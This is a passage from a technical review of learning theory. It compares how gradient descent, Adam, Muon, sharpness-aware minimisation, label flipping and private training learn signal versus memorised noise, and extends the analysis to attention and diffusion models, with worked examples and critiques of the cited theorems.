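Suppose that all these vectors have length 1 and that "China" also has a meaning for a second task, national symbols, with vectors a′ and b′. The word's vector is then 0.1a + b + 0.1a′ + b′. Its inner product is 1.1 with both "Beijing" (a + b) and "panda" (a′ + b′), so the word alone doesn't determine the answer. After the network adds a, the inner product with "Beijing" rises to 2.1 while the one with "panda" stays at 1.1, so the network outputs "Beijing".

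In the 2024 model, attention learns the b part of a feature and ignores the a part, whereas here it has to supply a while the residual stream carries b from the query to the answer. Bu and colleagues prove that training on prompts made of word–answer pairs doesn't achieve this, because the network memorises the b parts instead of extracting the task vector. Training on question-and-answer sentences works because a word such as "capital" in the question contains the a part directly. After this training, the 0-1 loss converges on both kinds of prompt.

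The 2025 model assumes that a and b are orthogonal, so it needs no change of basis. Each task also has only one pair ±b, which is enough to tell two countries apart. The paper limits its claims to some factual questions with one-token answers.

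## Comparing optimisers and training with wrong labels

Most of the proofs so far are about plain gradient descent, but few people train real networks that way. The two-patch model lets researchers compare training methods on the same data. Each method has its own update rules for a filter's responses to the signal and to the training backgrounds, and researchers use these rules to prove which response grows first.

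### Adam and sparse noise

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If a gradient stays at g for a while, the averages approach g and g², so the weight moves by ηg/|g|. That is a step of length η, however large or small g is. With small steps, Adam therefore behaves much like sign gradient descent:

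w ← w − η·sign(∇L).

In *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021) used this approximation to find data on which Adam fails and gradient descent succeeds. Their signal v has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Each background has Gaussian entries in s random positions and zeros almost everywhere else.

A step of sign gradient descent changes the response to v by η. It can change the response to a background by η times the sum of the absolute values of the background's entries. With s = 100 and σ_p = 0.1, signal and background both have a length of about 1, but the absolute values add up to 1 for the signal and about 8 for the background. Sign gradient descent can therefore fit a background about eight times as fast as it learns the signal. With gradient descent, the change in the response depends on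 the squared length, which is about the same for both. Gradient descent learns the signal first because every example contains it.

Fitting the backgrounds first need not ruin the predictions on new photographs. The data has a further ingredient, which is that every background also contains −αyv, a faint copy of the signal with the wrong sign. A filter's step along v then depends on the sign of a sum over the examples in which each contributes, apart from its label and its weight gᵢ,

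σ′(⟨w, yᵢv⟩) − α·σ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩).

With the cubic activation and α = 0.2, the second term is larger once the response to the backgrounds is more than about 2.2 times the response to the signal. From then on, each step moves the filter away from v.

The theorem covers activations max(0, z)^q with q ≥ 3 and a small penalty on large weights. Both methods reach zero training error, but gradient descent has a test error close to zero, while Adam's is at least about one half. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it only becomes important after the network's learned pattern is set. For a convex loss, Zou and colleagues prove that any positive penalty gives both methods nearly the same test error, so Adam's failure depends on the network being non-linear.

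They also trained 20 filters per class on 200 examples in 1,000 dimensions, with the values of s, σ_p and α used above. Both methods fitted the training set, but the test error was 0 for gradient descent and 0.884 for Adam. Adam's error is worse than guessing, as expected if the network has learned the signal backwards. The theorem requires that no two backgrounds share a non-zero position, which would take about 10¹³ dimensions for these values of n and s, ignoring constants. In the simulation, about 20 backgrounds were non-zero at each position, so the effect also occurs outside the conditions covered by the theorem.

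The theorem's result depends heavily on the assumed noise. Without the reversed copy, the signal response would keep growing by η per step. A rough estimate from the theorem's scales suggests that this response would be at least n times as large as the response to a new background once Adam had fitted the training backgrounds. Adam would then classify new photographs correctly despite having memorised the training photographs.

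The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes would not affect gradient descent, but it would spread the signal over all 1,000 entries. Because every example contains the signal, the signal would then determine the sign of most entries of the gradient, and sign gradient descent would learn it first. Zou and colleagues call their data an extreme case. They leave open the case of language, where Adam often does better than SGD.

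### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser, normalises whole matrices instead of single weights. It takes a running average M of a layer's gradient matrix, writes it as M = UΣVᵀ (the singular value decomposition) and updates the weights by

W ← W − η·UVᵀ.

Dropping Σ gives every direction present in the gradient the same strength. In the two-patch model, this would presumably remove much of the signal's advantage from appearing in every example. This is a guess based on the update rule. Two studies from 2026 compare Muon with other optimisers, but on different data.

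*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer classifier whose features combine a component shared by a block of classes with one specific to each class. At the same training loss, training with Muon gives larger margins than training with Adam or gradient descent, and spreads the learned features more evenly over different directions. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with Muon also performed better on corrupted images and text.

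*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a less favourable case. Its training images contain a handwritten digit and an added pixel feature, and the network trained with Muon relied more on the pixels. The paper concludes that no optimiser is always better at handling misleading features, because the outcome also depends on the data. Neither study tracks γ and ρ, so we can't tell from them when Muon would memorise backgrounds.

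### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. Each step first moves the weights uphill by a fixed distance τ, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

ε̂ = τ·∇L(W)/‖∇L(W)‖, W ← W − η·∇L(W + ε̂).

In *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain SAM's success by tracking which neurons are on at the perturbed weights. People often explain it through the curvature of the loss, but that explanation is hard to apply to ReLU networks because their gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off.

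Suppose a "car" filter responds to one car's background with 0.02. Raising this response would lower the loss, so SAM's uphill move reduces the response, say to −0.5. This turns the ReLU off, so the gradient at the disturbed weights has no term for that background. When SAM applies this gradient to the original weights, the response stays near 0.02. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a suitable τ, this happens whenever a filter responds to a background from its own class in the current batch.

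The filters learn the signal despite the disturbance. A filter that stops responding to μ starts responding to −μ, and the update rule moves it in the same direction in both cases, provided that most labels are right. The signal coefficient γ therefore reaches a constant size, while every noise coefficient stays below a constant.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues first extend Kou and colleagues' theorem from full gradient descent to SGD with small batches. A batch can by chance contain mostly wrong labels, so γ may fall in some steps. The noise coefficients also grow unevenly, because each changes only when its own example is in the batch. The proof therefore compares these coefficients after complete passes through the data and shows that enough batches contain a reasonable share of correctly labelled examples. The threshold is the same as for full gradient descent, so low test error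 requires n‖μ‖⁴ to be large compared with σ_p⁴d.

Starting training with SAM and then switching to SGD works with a much weaker signal than using SGD alone. With two patches, the test error is at most p + ε if ‖μ‖ is at least of order σ_p, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 examples and σ_p = 1, increasing d from 10⁴ to 10⁸ raises the signal length required for SGD alone from about 3 to about 32, ignoring constants, but hardly changes the length required when training starts with SAM.

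This result applies to a schedule that starts with SAM and ends with SGD. SAM prevents the memorisation needed to fit wrong labels, so only the final SGD phase can bring the training loss below ε. By then the signal response is of order 1, much larger than the leakage of about √(n/d) that memorisation causes on new photographs.

In simulations with 20 correctly labelled examples, 1,000 to 20,000 dimensions and signal lengths up to 10, SAM reached a low test error over a larger range of settings than gradient descent. Raising the learning rate of gradient descent from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 closed only part of the gap. The theorem for SGD doesn't predict this benefit of larger steps.

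On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise of increasing variance to the images and trained a wide residual network:

| Noise variance | SGD accuracy | SAM accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.69% | 97.19% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 95.87% | 96.57% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 92.40% | 93.37% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 79.50% | 80.37% | 0.87 |

The benefit is larger with noise than without it, as the theory suggests, but it is less than one percentage point in a setting where SGD loses 17 points.

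If SAM works by preventing early memorisation, it should help most at the start of training. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without SAM reached 76.4% accuracy. With τ = 0.02, switching to SAM after 10% of training gave 77.1%, and switching after 90% gave 76.6%. The earlier switch helped more, as predicted, but the gap was smaller with τ = 0.01 (76.9% and 76.7%), and SAM didn't help at all with τ = 0.05. These differences are too small to be strong evidence about the mechanism.

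### Flipping labels on purpose

SAM computes two gradients per step. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analyse a method that needs less computation. The training labels are correct, but at each step the algorithm flips each one with probability p, for that step only.

Their activation is max(0, z)². The early growth rules from the cubic case become

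A ← A + ‖μ‖²·A and B ← B + (‖ξ‖²/n)·B,

so both responses grow exponentially, and the signal's rate is n·SNR² times that of a background. When the SNR is well below 1/√n, plain gradient descent fits the backgrounds first. Huang and colleagues prove that its training loss then falls below any ε while its test error stays at 0.24 or more. With flipped labels, the training loss remains at a constant level but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²).

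At first the flips make little difference to memorisation. But once the network fits an example with margin z, a correct label pushes the margin up with strength 1/(1 + e^z), while a flipped label pushes it down with the much larger strength 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For p = 0.1, memorisation stops near z = log 9 ≈ 2.2, where the two balance on average because nine upward pushes of 0.1 match one downward push of 0.9.

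The same factors appear in the rule for the signal, so the signal would also stop growing under label smoothing, which replaces the random flips with their average. Every example would reach the balance point through its memorised background, and training would stop there. Huang and colleagues point out that label smoothing and random flips agree on average but can still behave differently because the flips are random.

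With the squared activation, each push changes a background response by a percentage of its current value. If an upward push adds 5% and a downward push removes 45%, the percentages from nine upward pushes and one downward push sum to zero, but the response ends up at 1.05⁹ × 0.55 ≈ 0.85 times its old value. Memorised responses therefore settle slightly below the balance point, at a level where the average push is still positive. The signal receives the average push from all n examples, in which the random flips mostly cancel, so it can keep growing.

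Under this explanation, the signal's remaining growth should be very slow, because the theorem requires a learning rate so small that these percentages are at most of order 1/(nm). But the proof's stated lower bound on the signal's growth rate doesn't include this factor. That rate is plausible only if the margins stay clearly below the balance point throughout.

The theorem's conditions are also narrower than they look. They require an SNR below about 1/√n and a dimension d above n², but their restriction on the starting weights can be met only if d ≥ n⁴ and ‖μ‖ ≤ σ_p·d^(1/8)/n, ignoring logarithms. For 100 examples in 10⁸ dimensions, this limits the SNR to at most 10⁻⁵, whereas the SNR condition alone would allow about 0.1.

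Each step needs no more computation than usual, but training takes longer. According to Huang and colleagues, reaching a low test error takes about 1/(n·SNR²) times as long as plain gradient descent takes to fit the training set. When n·SNR² = 0.01, that is 100 times as long.

In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions, a signal of length 2 and σ_p = 0.5, plain gradient descent drove the training loss almost to zero but did poorly on new data. With 10% of the labels flipped at each step, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 and the test accuracy rose steadily. Here n·SNR² is 1.6, which puts the simulation near the boundary of the low-SNR regime, and d/n² is only 0.05, too small for the error bound to be informative. In a second set of runs, with SNRs from 0.03 to 0.10 and 100 to 700 examples, test accuracy was perfect over a wider range of these settings with flips than without.

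Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Flipping labels raised test accuracy, and the improvement was larger when the noise was stronger.

The three theoretical comparisons use different activations and data, so they don't rank the methods:

| | Adam | SAM, then SGD | Label flips during training |
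|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU to the power q ≥ 3 | ReLU | Squared ReLU |
| Noise | Sparse, with a reversed copy of the signal | Gaussian | Gaussian, perpendicular to μ |
| Wrong labels in the data | None | A fraction p | None |
| Test error | At least about 1/2 | At most p + ε | At most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) |
| Plain gradient descent or SGD | Close to 0 | At least p + 0.1 if the signal is weak | At least 0.24 |

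The theorem for SAM requires ‖μ‖ to be at least of order σ_p, while the theorem for label flips requires it to be below σ_p·d^(1/8)/n. Both conditions can hold only if d is at least n⁸, which is 10¹⁶ for 100 examples.

### Private training

The goal of private training is differential privacy, which requires that replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^β, apart from a small allowance δ. The number β is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Noisy gradient descent aims for this by adding a fresh Gaussian vector z to each gradient:

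w ← w − η(∇L + z).

The random vectors add up over time, and their sum changes the filter's responses to both signal and backgrounds. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* finds that, for the activation max(0, z)^q with q > 2, the network learns the signal if n·SNR^q and n·β·SNR are both at least of order 1, up to logarithmic factors. Cao and colleagues found the first condition for ordinary training. The second is new, and the paper concludes from it that private training needs a stronger signal.

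The paper assumes that β is at least 1/√n, though, so the second condition follows from the first. If n·SNR^q ≥ 1, the SNR is at least n^(−1/q), so n·β·SNR is at least n^(1/2 − 1/q), which is above 1 for every q > 2. The second condition could matter only for smaller budgets, or because of the hidden logarithmic factors.

Simulations support the conclusion better than the theorem does. With an SNR of 0.6, private training with budgets of 5 and 1 closely followed ordinary training. With a budget of 0.2, noise memorisation did not stay below signal learning at this SNR, but it did at an SNR of 3. At an SNR of 0.2, both ordinary and private training memorised noise.

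The paper's guarantee for new data is weak because its bound on the test error contains the term exp((nβ)^(−1−1/q)), which is above 1 and so does not restrict a probability. The paper also proves privacy only for typical data sets from the two-patch model, whereas the usual definition covers every possible data set. This is because the analysis leaves out clipping, the step in which practical algorithms shorten large gradients to limit each example's influence.

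### When the data contains wrong labels

Label flips that change at every step discourage memorisation because the network can't fit all of them, but a label that stays wrong throughout training encourages it, because the network can fit that label by memorising the example's background. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that this happens in two stages when n·SNR² is of constant order.

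They use the two-patch model with the ordinary ReLU. Write γ for the average signal coefficient of the filters in one class and ρᵢ for the average amount they have memorised of background i. The margins on the recorded labels are then approximately

- ρᵢ + γ for a correctly labelled example,
- ρᵢ − γ for a wrongly labelled one.

In the first stage, all examples contribute to the gradient with similar strength, and the signal grows slightly faster than any single background. If γ reaches 1 when every ρᵢ is 0.7, correctly labelled examples have a margin of 1.7 and wrongly labelled ones have a margin of −0.3. The network then fits all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones; for example, it still classifies a car labelled "cat" as a car.

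At this point a wrongly labelled example pushes almost four times as hard as a correctly labelled one (gᵢ is 0.57 against 0.15). In the second stage, the wrongly labelled example's background coefficient keeps growing until it exceeds γ and the network predicts the wrong label. Wrongly labelled examples also push against the signal, so γ can fall for a while. Han and colleagues show that γ can't fall to zero, because a smaller γ lowers the margins of correctly labelled examples and raises those of wrongly labelled ones, which brings their pushes closer together.

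The training loss eventually falls below any ε. When it does, the test error is at least p/2, where p is the label-flip rate in both classes.

### Why this is compatible with benign overfitting

Kou and colleagues found that a ReLU network trained on wrong labels can have nearly the lowest possible test error. The two results differ in their signal strength and in how they measure error:

| | Kou and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
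|---|---|---|
| n·SNR² | Small | Of constant order |
| Early training | Backgrounds dominate, so the network fits wrong labels too | Signal dominates, so the network fits only correct labels |
| Backgrounds in the test data | New | Training backgrounds plus new noise |
| Label used to measure test error | Recorded label | True label |
| Test error after long training | Close to p if n‖μ‖⁴ is large compared with σ_p⁴d | At least p/2 |

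The difference in signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) explains why only one of them has two stages. The final error depends on the test backgrounds. Han and colleagues build each test photograph from a randomly chosen training background and fresh noise. They justify this by noting that some real features recur in training and test data but are unrelated to the label.

With probability p, the background comes from a wrongly labelled example. Suppose that example was a photograph of a car labelled "cat", so the network has learned to output "cat" when its background appears. If the new photograph also shows a car, which happens half the time, the background outweighs the signal and the output is wrong. Multiplying the two probabilities gives p/2. For p = 0.1, the network's error rate is at least 5% measured against the true labels, or 14% against the recorded labels, which Kou and colleagues use.

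If the backgrounds were entirely new, the memorised noise would contribute only about √(n/d). The theorem requires d to be larger than n², so this is below 1/√n. As long as γ remains of constant size, a contribution this small would rarely change an answer, and the same network would probably count as a case of benign overfitting.

In the setting of Kou and colleagues, memorisation is harmless only if the test photographs don't contain backgrounds from the training set. The network responds far more strongly to a memorised background than to the signal. If the test photographs reused those backgrounds, the background would usually determine the network's answer, and the error would be close to one half even if every training label were correct.

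### Stopping early

Stopping training at the end of the first stage avoids the damage. Han and colleagues prove that the error on true labels is then at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for some constant C′, even with reused backgrounds, because γ is larger than every ρᵢ. The training loss at that point is also at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 on every correctly labelled example and at least log 2 on every wrongly labelled one. This supports sample selection, a common practice that treats examples with a high loss as probably mislabelled.

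Nobody can calculate the right stopping time for real data, so Han and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy on held-out examples is highest. Early stopping also needs a period in which the network has learned the signal more strongly than the noise. When n·SNR² is small, as in the theorem of Kou and colleagues, the network fits the wrong labels along with the correct ones, and there is no such period.

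In a simulation with 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions, a signal of length 20 and 10% wrong labels, accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples dropped to zero and then rose. The largest signal coefficient exceeded the noise coefficients at first, but the largest noise coefficients on wrongly labelled examples later overtook it. With correct labels, the signal coefficient stayed larger throughout. Here n·SNR² was 20, so a quantity of "constant order" can be well above 1 in practice.

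Han and colleagues then trained a VGG network on the aeroplane and car images in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped examples again fell before rising to 100%. Maps of the pixels that influenced the predictions highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and scattered background areas at epochs 81 and 121. The maps cover only a few images, but they agree with the accuracy curves.

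Test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels. CIFAR-10's test images are new photographs, not training backgrounds with noise added, so literal reuse of training backgrounds can't explain the lower accuracy. Real backgrounds may resemble one another enough for memorised content to carry over to test images, or the signal may be too weak for benign overfitting. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

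## Extending the proof to attention and diffusion models

Researchers have extended the analysis of signal and noise to transformers and diffusion models. The networks in most of the proofs so far apply the same filters to every patch and add up the responses. In a transformer, attention gives some patches more weight than others, and training changes these weights. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and needs no labels.

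### A vision transformer with one signal patch

Bu and colleagues start their attention matrices as multiples of the identity, which favours matching examples from the beginning. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, start from random matrices and train them all together. Their images have M patches. One patch contains the signal, which is the vector μ₊ for a car and μ₋ for a cat. The two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The other patches contain Gaussian noise, and in one of them the noise is 5√M times as strong as in the rest. All the labels are correct.

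The network processes an image in three steps.

1. The matrices W_Q and W_K turn each patch into a query vector and a key vector. The inner product of one patch's query with another patch's key is an attention score. For each query, the softmax function turns the M scores into weights.
2. The matrix W_V and a fixed output vector w_O turn each patch x into a single number, its value v(x) = ⟨x, W_V w_O⟩.
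3. Each query averages the values using its own weights, and the output is the mean of these M averages.

If all the attention weights are equal, the output is the average of the values, so the network is a linear classifier. It classifies correctly if v(μ₊) is positive, v(μ₋) is negative and the noise patches have small values.

γ measures how far training has moved the value of a signal, and ρ measures the same for one noise patch in one training image. These coefficients alone no longer determine the output, because a patch with a large value contributes little if it gets little attention. The proof therefore also has to track the inner products between the queries and keys of signal and noise patches.

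### How attention and values reinforce each other

A gradient step on a photograph of a car raises the signal's value, v(μ₊), in proportion to ‖μ‖² and to the attention the signal patch receives. It also changes the value of a noise patch in proportion to that patch's squared length and the attention it receives.

The values in turn determine where attention moves. Raising the attention score of one patch slightly changes a query's average in proportion to

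(weight of the patch) × (value of the patch − current average).

For a car, gradient descent therefore raises the scores of patches with above-average values and lowers the others. If four patches have equal weight, with a value of 0.4 for the signal patch and 0 for the three noise patches, the average is 0.1. The expression is then 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.075 for the signal patch and 0.25 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.025 for each noise patch. If a noise patch had the largest value, the same rule would shift attention toward it.

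Random starting matrices don't guarantee that the signal has the largest value, so the proof has three stages. In the first, the signal's value grows until it is at least 3M times as large as that of any noise patch. From then on, attention moves steadily towards the signal. In the second stage, the gᵢ stay close to one half and the signal's value grows linearly. The ratio of attention on the signal to attention on any noise patch grows at least quadratically with time, so nearly all the attention ends up on the signal. In the third stage, the gᵢ shrink, the signal's value grows logarithmically and the training loss falls below ε.

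On a new photograph, the queries of the noise patches may attend less to the signal, because training never adjusted them to this noise. The network still classifies the photograph with a large margin, since W_V has learned mostly the signal.

### Where the threshold comes from

Attention is nearly uniform at the start of training, so the values grow at the same relative rates as the responses of a ReLU filter. In this model, the SNR is defined by the weaker noise patches. The signal's value grows about n·SNR²/2 times as fast as the value of one of these patches. For the strong noise patch, this ratio is smaller by a factor of 25M.

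Jiang and colleagues prove that the training loss falls below ε in both of the following cases:

- If n·SNR² is at least of constant order, the test loss is close to zero.
- If 1/(n·SNR²) is at least of constant order, the test loss stays at a constant level.

The constants must be far apart, because otherwise both statements would apply when n·SNR² = 1. The paper's formula for the length of the first stage makes sense only if n·SNR² is above 1,500M³, which is about 6 million for M = 16 patches. For 100 examples, ε = 0.01 and an SNR of 1, the theorem also requires about 10⁸ dimensions for the queries and keys and about 10¹⁶ for the patches, ignoring constants and logarithms.

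The simulations fit the simple growth-rate argument much better than these constants suggest. They used 16 patches in 1,024 dimensions and 2 to 20 training images, and the boundary between low and high test loss roughly followed n·SNR² = 1,000. The strong noise patch was 20 times as strong as the others, so by that argument the signal's value and that patch's value should grow equally fast at n·SNR² = 2 × 20² = 800.

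Jiang and colleagues conclude that their transformer needs fewer examples than the convolutional network of Cao and colleagues when the SNR is below 1, because n·SNR² is then larger than n·SNR^q. The transformer doesn't have this advantage over the ordinary ReLU network of Kou and colleagues. With an SNR of 0.1 and 10,000 dimensions, n·SNR² reaches 1 at 100 examples, while n·d·SNR⁴, the corresponding quantity for the ReLU network, reaches 1 at a single example. The comparison is rough, because one theorem bounds the test loss and the other bounds the test error.

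*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* extends the analysis to training on images in which an attacker can move each patch by up to τ. It gives all the noise patches the same strength. If τ is at most about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the dimension of the queries and keys, the condition on n·SNR² stays the same. A larger τ, up to the order of ‖μ‖, cancels the difference between signal and noise in the attention updates. The attention weights then stay nearly uniform, the transformer behaves like a linear classifier, and the theorem requires n·SNR² to be at least of order 1/ε. With d_h = 10⁸, this change happens when τ is about 5% of the signal's length, ignoring constants.

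### Attention with wrong labels

Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, object that Jiang and colleagues use only correct labels. They consider wrong labels essential for testing whether fitting the training data conflicts with generalisation. Their network uses one vector to give each patch an attention score and another to give it a value. Both vectors start at zero, and each training label is wrong with probability p.

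The first gradient step changes only the values. The signal's value becomes about (1 − 2p)·n·SNR²/2 times as large as the value of a training noise patch. In one simulation, with 200 examples, two patches and 5% wrong labels, the signal's value is twice as large, so the network fits the correct labels and none of the wrong ones.

The wrongly labelled examples then have the largest gᵢ. In the second step, attention on these examples moves to their noise patches, and the network fits every label. A new photograph doesn't contain the memorised noise, so its signal patch still determines the answer and the test error is close to p. Two steps are enough only because the step size is large. With a smaller one, benign overfitting took about 150 steps.

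The theorem requires the SNR to be at least a constant times 1/√n. For a smaller SNR, Magen and colleagues prove that the model misclassifies at least 1/16 of new correctly labelled examples if its weights have the largest possible margin for their length. Gradient descent may not find those weights, but simulations with gradient descent in 900 dimensions also had a boundary, near n·SNR² = 2.1.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, train only the attention and keep the values fixed. Their network can't store a background in its values, so it can fit a wrong label only by attending to a patch whose value favours the wrong class. Their images therefore include a patch with a weak signal from the other class.

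When n·SNR² is large, the correctly labelled examples draw attention to the signal in every image, and the network never fits the wrong labels. When n·SNR² is small, the network fits all the labels early but generalises much later. The signal's attention score grows only like n·SNR²·log t, so the time needed to generalise is proportional to exp(1/(n·SNR²)). This exponential is about 22,000 for n·SNR² = 0.1 and almost 500 million for 0.05.

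In their simulations, with 20 examples, eight patches and 20% wrong labels, all three outcomes appeared:

| Dimension | Signal length | n·SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 100% |

In the last row, the network fits only the correct labels. The first row shows harmful overfitting, which Sakamoto and Sato expect when SNR² is well below 1/√d, because overlaps between random noise vectors then hide the signal from the attention mechanism. Here SNR² is 0.005 and 1/√d is 0.014. Their theorem for benign overfitting requires SNR² to be at least about d^(−1/4), so it does not cover the range between the two thresholds.

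Results on real data were less clear. Sakamoto and Sato also trained the last attention layer of BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic, with 10% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% as the training set grew from 20 to 1,000 articles. The theorem doesn't predict this drop, because more examples at the same SNR should help.

Whether the values can change explains much of the difference between the three sets of results:

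| | Jiang and colleagues | Magen and colleagues | Sakamoto and Sato |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Attention and values | Attention and values | Attention only |
| Wrong labels | None | A fraction p | A fraction p |
| Large n·SNR² | Low test loss | All labels fitted, error close to p | Only correct labels fitted, low error |
| Small n·SNR² | High test loss | Error of at least 1/16 for the largest-margin weights | All labels fitted, low error after very long training |

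### Learning to denoise instead of classify

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, the program mixes an image x with fresh Gaussian noise ε to get αx + βε, and the network has to predict ε. We call ε "static" to distinguish it from the background ξ, which is part of the image.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, study this task on two-patch images with perpendicular signals for the two classes. Their network applies

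f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ ⟨wᵣ, x⟩²·wᵣ

to each patch. Each filter responds to a pattern and then adds a copy of itself to the output. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction, averaged over all possible static, and each level of static has its own network. For comparison, they train a classifier on the same images with the same squared activation but fixed output weights.

If we expand the squared error and average over the static, the term that drives learning is proportional to −‖w‖²⟨w, x⟩. Gradient descent on this term pushes a filter along x with a strength of ‖w‖², however strongly the filter already responds to x. Leaving out constants, the responses A to the signal and B to one background grow early in training as

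A ← A + ‖w‖²‖μ‖² and B ← B + ‖w‖²‖ξ‖²/n.

The factor ‖w‖² is the same in both rules, so the ratio of A to B settles on the order of n·SNR². In the classifier, the squared activation makes both responses grow exponentially, as in the analysis of label flips. Suppose the signal's growth rate is twice the background's and both responses start at 0.001. When the classifier's response to the signal reaches 1, its response to the background is about 0.03. In the diffusion model, the ratio stays close to 2.

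Han and colleagues state this as two theorems. For a fixed number of filters, the diffusion model's training path contains a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at which the ratio of signal to noise responses is still of order n·SNR². The classifier reaches a training loss of at most 0.1 with only the signal response of constant size if n·SNR² is above one constant, and with only the noise response of constant size if n·SNR² is below another.

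The diffusion model's features, which the paper describes as balanced, are balanced only when n·SNR² is close to 1. If n·SNR² is 100, the signal dominates in both models. At the stationary point, each of the diffusion model's filters responds about equally strongly to both signals, so no filter learns only cars. Both theorems require d to be at least of order n⁷m⁵. For 30 images, that is more than 10¹⁰ dimensions even with a single filter.

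In simulations with 30 images, 1,000 dimensions and 20 filters, the classifier learned mostly noise when n·SNR² was 0.75 and mostly signal when it was 6.75. In both settings, the diffusion model's ratio of signal to noise learning settled at a value of the order of n·SNR². Han and colleagues then placed handwritten zeros and ones next to patches of Gaussian noise and trained both models on 100 of these images. The classifier relied mainly on the noise patch when the digits were faint and mainly on the digit when they were stronger. The diffusion model learned both patches each time.

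Han and colleagues suggest that balanced learning may explain why classifiers built from diffusion models resist small changes to the input. In the two-patch model, though, learning noise means memorising training backgrounds, which doesn't help the network denoise new images.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that diffusion models also learn simple statistics of the data before more complex ones. It combines experiments with an analysis of SGD in simplified models.

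### Whether diffusion models can overfit benignly

In *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) count overfitting as benign only if the network denoises both training images and new images almost perfectly. They argue that these goals conflict when there is little noise. The best denoiser for the training set moves a slightly noisy image towards the nearest training image, whereas the best denoiser for the true distribution moves it towards the nearest plausible image, which may not be in the training set.

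No network can be close to both denoisers if they are far apart. If their outputs are a and b, any other output s satisfies

‖s − a‖² + ‖s − b‖² ≥ ½‖a − b‖².

Farghly and colleagues prove a version of this for the average errors, whatever the architecture. They conclude that a network can do well on both only if

n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−k/2),

where k is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which images can vary, and σ is the standard deviation of the faintest static that matters. For 32 × 32 colour images, d is 3,072. If σ is 0.001, the bound is about 200,000 images for k = 30 and 40 billion for k = 60.

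The bound is very sensitive to σ. Farghly and colleagues mention 10⁻⁵ as a common choice for the smallest noising time, which gives a σ of about 0.0045 on the paper's time scale. At that σ, 8σ√d is about 2 and the bound is below one image. The paper's conclusion about most practical settings therefore depends partly on its other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from a linear network. In regression with more dimensions than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the smallest set ignores directions in which the training inputs don't vary. Denoising has only one best linear solution, which treats those directions as if real images never varied along them. For data with variance 1 and added noise with variance 0.01, the network pulls inputs back along those directions about 100 times too strongly.

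The experiments used U-Nets, a standard architecture for diffusion models, trained to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. Small networks produced poor images, larger ones produced good new images, and the largest copied training images. As network size increased, the test error fell and then rose again, but early stopping prevented the rise. Training one network on a range of noise levels also reduced overfitting, and it lowered the test error unless the range was too wide.

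The impossibility result of Farghly and colleagues doesn't conflict with the theorem of Han and colleagues. The impossibility result depends on faint static, whereas Han and colleagues keep α and β at constant size, so their static never becomes faint. They show only that the gradient vanishes, which doesn't mean that the training loss is low, and they don't bound the error on new images. Their network may not overfit in the sense of Farghly and colleagues. If a larger network did fit the training images almost perfectly at faint static, the impossibility result would imply that it fails on new ones. Because the backgrounds vary in d − 2 directions, success would require a number of images exponential in d, but Han and colleagues require n to be below about d^(1/7).

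The result also does not contradict the theorems on benign overfitting in classification. Classification depends only on the sign of the output, which a little leakage from memorised backgrounds rarely changes. Denoising requires every coordinate to be correct, including those of the background.

### Transferring filters between tasks

*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* keeps the ReLU network and the classification task but changes the starting weights. It trains one network on n₁ examples of a first task, copies a fraction a of its filters into a second network and starts the second network's other filters at random. The second network then trains on n₂ examples of a second task. The first task has signal s + t₁ and noise level σ₁, and the second has signal s + t₂ and noise level σ₂. As before, the tasks share the part s.

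Without transfer, the result of Kou and colleagues applies, so a low test error requires n₂‖s + t₂‖⁴/(σ₂⁴d) to be large. With transfer, the corresponding quantity is

(a²n₁²‖s‖⁴/σ₁⁴ + n₂²‖s + t₂‖⁴/σ₂⁴) / (d·(a²n₁σ₂²/σ₁² + n₂)).

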